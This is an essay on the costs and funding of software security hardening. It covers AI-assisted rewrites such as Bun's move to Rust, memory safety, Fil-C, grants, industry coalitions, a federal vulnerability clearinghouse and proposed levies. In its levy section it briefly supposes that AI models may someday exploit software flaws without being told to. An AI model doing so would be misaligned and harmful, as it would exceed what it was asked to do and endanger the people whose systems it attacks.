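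Bun also shows how much work can follow the translation. The team found and fixed 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, completed 11 rounds of AI security review, and set up a system that continuously feeds Bun's code strange inputs to see what breaks. About 4% of the new Rust code was still inside blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. Bun's AI-written *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks in May and concluded that most could be removed. Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries.

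Still, the result seems good. Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. Anthropic, which owns Bun, began shipping the Rust version inside its coding tool in June, and Willison (2026) quotes the comment that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic and used its model, so he has an interest in the rewrite looking like a success.

Switching users to rewritten code can cost far more than the rewrite itself. Suppose AI and a few engineers rewrite a 50,000-line library for $1 a line, or $50,000. If 10,000 companies use the library, and each spends 20 hours at $100 an hour testing its products with the new version, the testing costs $20 million in total. That is 400 times the cost of the rewrite, and each company has to pay its share from its own budget. A company that sees little benefit for itself may keep the old version.

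Somebody also has to maintain the new code. A maintainer who has written C for twenty years may not know Rust, and may reasonably refuse to take over a hundred thousand unfamiliar lines. If the old project continues alongside the new one, volunteers have two versions to patch. Bradley and Sastry set aside $10 million for grants to maintainers and five staff to help with adoption, but the funding ends after five years.

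They estimate that the rewrite would save $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, and that 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory. Each memory flaw removed would then save $27,000 on average, so the total reaches $2 billion only if the old code has about one vulnerability per thousand lines. If it has a tenth as many, the saving is about $190 million, still nearly twice the budget. The calculation leaves out users' switching costs, and the $20 million for one library in the example above would offset about a tenth of that smaller saving.

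### Flaws that a safer language removes

Wallach gives the example of a short C program that reserves space for an eight-character password. The value that records whether the password was correct may be stored right next to that space in memory. C doesn't check the length of what the user types, so someone can enter a string long enough to overwrite that value and get in without the password.

A memory-safe language prevents this. In Rust, a piece of text is stored with its length, and the program can't write past the end. The compiler also tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it. These rules remove whole classes of flaw from the code they cover, including flaws nobody has found yet, while a patch removes only the one flaw that was reported.

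Wallach had an AI model translate the example into Rust, and it did so correctly. But the translated program still contains the secret password, so anyone who can read the code can learn it. A faithful translation will keep logic errors like this one, where the program does exactly what its author wrote but what the author wrote is insecure.

A memory-safe language could have prevented PHP's memory flaw. It would not have prevented the Log4j flaw, because Java is already memory-safe and the feature involved worked as Log4j's developers had built it. Nor would rewriting software in such a language remove the default passwords behind the Mirai attack. Wallach puts memory errors at roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. Rewriting those systems would not necessarily stop 70% of break-ins, since an intruder can use one of the remaining flaws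 or trick an employee.

A rewrite could get more protection for the money by starting with the most dangerous code. Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of a program that read outside data such as a PDF or a web request. They are the first code that an attacker's data reaches, and he says hand-written ones are arguably the source of 80% of the published vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. If parsers make up a tenth of a program, rewriting them might remove most of its memory flaws for a tenth of the cost of rewriting the whole program.

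### Recompiling old code with Fil-C

A rival plan would leave the source code almost unchanged. Fil-C, by the compiler engineer Filip Pizlo, is a new compiler for C and C++ programs. An ordinary C program finds data through pointers, which are addresses in memory, and a faulty pointer can lead anywhere. Fil-C gives each pointer a hidden record of the block of memory it may reach, and checks that record whenever the program uses the pointer. It also keeps a block from being reused while anything still points to it. Fil-C stops any program that breaks these rules, so Wallach's password program would crash if given an overlong password.

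Recompiling existing code avoids much of the problem of proving that a translation is equivalent, and maintainers keep a language they know. A team could recompile a suitable program in days, but it also has to recompile the libraries the program uses, and some code needs changes first. The recompiled program uses more memory and runs slower, sometimes several times slower.

Whether Fil-C is cheaper than a rewrite depends largely on how busy the program is. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on servers, and the program it wants to protect uses a fifth of them. If Fil-C halves the program's speed, the company needs another $2 million of servers every year. Rewriting 500,000 lines at $1 each would cost $500,000 once. But a small utility whose server is idle most of the day would hardly notice the slowdown.

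The two plans work well together, because developers could recompile a neglected program now and later rewrite the parts where speed matters. Neither plan removes logic errors, and both can replace a break-in with a crash. According to Wallach, a Rust program that stopped when a value was missing caused an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025. For most systems a crash is better than a break-in, but a hospital may not want its monitoring software to stop without warning.

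Newer processors can also catch some memory errors. Apple's latest phones and computers tag blocks of memory and stop a program that writes across a boundary. Wallach asks what to do with all the computers without such processors, and the main answer is to replace them.

### The part of the bill that isn't code

Both plans need source code, a way to install the result and someone to do it. A discontinued router may lack all three. If a country has 10 million such routers, replacing them at $80 each would cost $800 million, about eight times the budget of the Great Refactor.

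Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, and the operator may have to stop production to update one. If a one-day stop costs a factory $500,000, the factory pays that to install a patch even when the patch is free. Rewritten software may also need new approval from a safety regulator. Wallach reports that companies already sell Rust tools qualified for use in cars, with plans for aircraft, trains and spacecraft, so the language is becoming less of an obstacle.

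For small utilities and hospitals, the largest cost is staff. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each security engineer looked after ten of them and cost $150,000 a year, the country would need 5,000 engineers, at a total cost of $750 million a year. The work is expensive for large organisations too. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j alone, which at $100 an hour is about $3.3 million of staff time.

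These assumptions are rough. At the Great Refactor's rate, rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 billion once, while staff for America's water systems alone would cost that much every sixteen months. If the $1,000 estimate is closer to the truth for old code, rewriting would make up most of the total cost, and society could afford only a small part of it.

### Grants, prizes and free AI

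Donors and governments are paying for some of this work already.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it has paid for |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, ordinary grants | over $7 million | 2025 | Security engineers, over 60 audits, registries |
| AI and cloud companies, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Announced March 2026 | AI tools and help for open-source projects |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | over €23 million | Roughly 2022–24 | Work on about 60 open-source technologies |
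| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | 2023–25 | Systems that find and repair flaws |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | up to $100 million in AI use, $4 million in cash | From April 2026 | Searches for flaws, donations |

The figures in Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* show how little money there is for each project. In 2025, the fund spent half its money on security engineers at large open-source foundations, and its audits cost about $20,000 each. The new $12.5 million is supposed to help at least 10,000 critical projects use AI to find and fix flaws. That is $1,250 per project, or twelve and a half hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Some projects will need only a tool and a guide, but PHP's memory flaw took several people ten weeks.

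The same money is much larger relative to the backlog of reported flaws. In early November 2026, maintainers still had 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic. At the $3,000 per repair that Bradley and Sastry assume, fixing them all would cost about $13 million, slightly more than the whole round. For that backlog, finding people who know the code is probably a bigger obstacle than finding the money.

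Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which grew out of the fund that paid for PHP's audit, pays for maintenance as well as new work. It has funded Log4j, among other projects. But users everywhere benefit from what German taxpayers fund, so other governments also face a volunteer's dilemma.

DARPA funds methods more than repairs. Wallach proposed the idea behind TRACTOR, DARPA's programme for translating C into Rust, in December 2022. DARPA announced it in July 2024, and its six research teams started in June 2025. AI models improved so much in the meantime that Wallach asks in his slides whether the programme is still needed. He thinks it is, because a team won't abandon working code without evidence that the replacement behaves the same way.

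Free AI access is the largest item in the table, but its value is hard to compare with cash because the companies are giving away their own product, which costs them less than the list price. At Bun's rate, $100 million of AI use would be enough to translate about 325 million lines of code, three times the Great Refactor's target. But AI is only a twentieth of the Great Refactor's budget, so somebody else would still have to pay for most of the work.

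Companies also pay for security through their own payrolls. OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*, from 2022, cites an informal poll in which members reported spending over $110 million on open-source security, with nearly a hundred full-time staff. This spending exceeds any cash grant in the table, though the companies choose which projects benefit.

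### The industry coalitions of 2026

AI has made it harder for companies to leave the repairs to someone else. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that the team behind OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. Banks told the security company Chainguard that AI had uncovered flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Poireault counts five new industry projects to help, all announced between May and July 2026.

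The best-funded effort is Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. When they launched it in May, Red Hat described a commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. That is about $250,000 per engineer, roughly a year's pay and benefits in the United States, so the money can't cover many years of full-time work by all of them. Some of it may also be salaries that IBM would have paid anyway. IBM (2026) reports a first result in July, a catalogue of more than 6,500 repaired and certified open-source components.

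Lightwell is a commercial product sold to companies by subscription, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer*. This gets around free riding, but it also means that a bank will probably get repairs for an old component sooner than a county hospital will. The hospital still benefits whenever IBM's engineers send a repair back to the original project.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June, is closer to a public good. Linux Foundation (2026) lists about twenty founding members, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and JPMorganChase. They will share a team that checks reports, writes fixes with maintainers and returns them to the original project for everyone to use. If a critical component has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort. This would fill a gap that donations alone can't, because an abandoned project has no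 maintainer to pay.

Alpha-Omega is providing seed money for Akrites, and members are contributing staff and funding, but the announcement gives no amounts. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) said in August that Akrites would start accepting reports the following month. It is too new to judge by results. JPMorganChase's security chief wants it to measure success by how many systems have installed a patch, which would be a much tougher test than counting published patches.

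The members don't all agree on how to organise the work. The head of RapidFort, a security company that belongs to Akrites, warned against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls". RapidFort competes for some of the same customers as the subscription services, but the concern is reasonable. If five coalitions each repair the same flaw in their own copy, they pay for it five times, and the volunteers may get five different patches to review.

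### The White House clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 required a national clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched in July as Gold Eagle. Its job is to collect reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws matter most and help get patches to the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury Department leads it, with help from CISA and the Department of War.

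Gold Eagle came with little visible funding. White House (2026) says it uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the initiative coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them, so it can't force anyone to act.

Reports reach Gold Eagle through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff have coordinated the disclosure of flaws for decades. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that they have the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Hiring enough analysts would be cheap. If Gold Eagle handled a tenth of the nearly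 17,000 flaws published in October, and each took four hours, it would need about 45 analysts, who would cost $9 million a year at $200,000 each.

Even with more analysts, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would see only some of the flaws, because most researchers will keep reporting to the vendor or maintainer first. Luta Security also argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. And a database of serious unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers, as is the EU's reporting platform.

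The clearinghouse could be most useful to the organizations that have to install patches. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about flaws and what they can do about them. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, describes how this could work in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. It takes part in Gold Eagle so that it can pass on what its members need. A small utility could then learn which patch to install first without reading thousands of notices, though it would still need someone to install it.

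### How the money compares with the bill

The cash grants and prizes in the table total roughly $80 million over about four years. Some of this may be counted twice, since Anthropic both gives to Alpha-Omega's round and lists its own donations. The total is close to the Great Refactor's $98 million, but the funders have already committed or spent the money on other things, including audits, prizes and registries. At $1,000 a line, $80 million would pay for rewriting only 80,000 lines.

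Companies are spending far more on AI itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centres, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about $84 million an hour. Four years of cash grants and prizes for hardening add up to less than an hour of that spending, and the Great Refactor would cost about as much as 70 minutes of it.

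This comparison shows that the money exists, but not that anyone is behaving irrationally, because a data centre earns money for the company that builds it, while a safer library mostly protects other people. Hardening would also need far less than $740 billion in its first year, since the projects would run out of qualified reviewers long before they could spend that much.

### Ways to raise more

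The methods differ in who would pay, how long the money would take to arrive, and which steps it would reach.

| Method | Who would pay | Likely wait | Steps it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on software vendors | Vendors and their customers | Years | All, if the law provides for it |
| Levy on AI developers | AI companies and their customers | Years | All, if the law provides for it |
| Public budgets | Taxpayers | A year or more | All |
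| Matching grants | Taxpayers and sponsors | Months, once there is a budget | Mainly review and repair |
| Free AI access | AI companies | Days or weeks | Finding, confirming and drafting repairs |

A levy would solve the free-rider problem, because no company could wait for the others to pay. The world spends about $1.2 trillion a year on software, so a worldwide levy of 0.1% would raise $1.2 billion a year, enough to pay for the Great Refactor twelve times over. A country with a third of the market could raise $400 million by itself. The United States has long paid for cleaning up oil spills in a similar way, with a tax on each barrel of oil.

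A flat levy wouldn't reward good security, though, because a careful vendor would pay the same rate as a careless one. The careful vendor could even cut its own security budget to offset the levy. A government could give discounts to vendors with better records, but it would need a reliable way to measure security, and the history of seals and certificates suggests that this is difficult.

A levy on AI developers has a different justification, which is that it would charge them for a risk they impose on others. Their models speed up the discovery of flaws and may someday exploit them without being told to. A levy of 0.1% on the four companies' capital spending would raise $740 million, but it would miss developers in other countries and anyone who runs a freely downloadable model. Taxing AI use instead of data centres would also make it more expensive for defenders to search their own code.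 Either levy would need a new law, which could take years, judging by the EU's experience with product rules.

Public budgets are better suited to security costs that bring in no revenue, such as an engineer for a rural water system. The US infrastructure law of 2021 provided $1 billion over four years for cybersecurity in state and local government. Spread evenly over about 90,000 local governments, that is less than $2,800 a year each, enough for a few days of an expert's time. The main weakness of public funding is that the next government can cut it, while a new employee's salary must be paid every year.

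Matching grants could lead companies that already have some reason to pay for security to spend more on it. In the earlier example, a bank paid for testing a shared library until another hour, which cost $150, was worth only $150 to it. If a government paid half, the bank would continue until the next hour was worth only $75 to it. That hour would still be worth about $1,900 to the 1,000 small firms together, so testing would still stop too soon, but the library would be safer. A government could start quickly by matching donations to existing foundations. It would have to restrict the match to security work, because sponsors often prefer new features.

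AI companies can give maintainers free access to their tools almost immediately, and some already do. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme also provides experts who help maintainers confirm flaws and finish repairs. Without such help, free tools may just leave tired volunteers with more reports to read. A donor could avoid this by including money for review in every grant of AI access. If $100 of AI use finds flaws that take $1,000 of an engineer's time to repair, a $10 million programme should spend about $9 million on people.

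Installation is the hardest step to fund because the money has to reach thousands of separate operators. Paying each one to hire its own engineers would require people who are scarce as well as money, since the 5,000 engineers for America's water systems would have to leave other jobs or spend years in training. A shared service could use fewer people by managing updates for hundreds of utilities, with AI agents doing the routine testing. Gold Eagle or a state government could fund such a service within a normal budget cycle. But an intruder who broke into the service could reach every utility it managed, so its security would need a much larger budget than any of its customers could afford.
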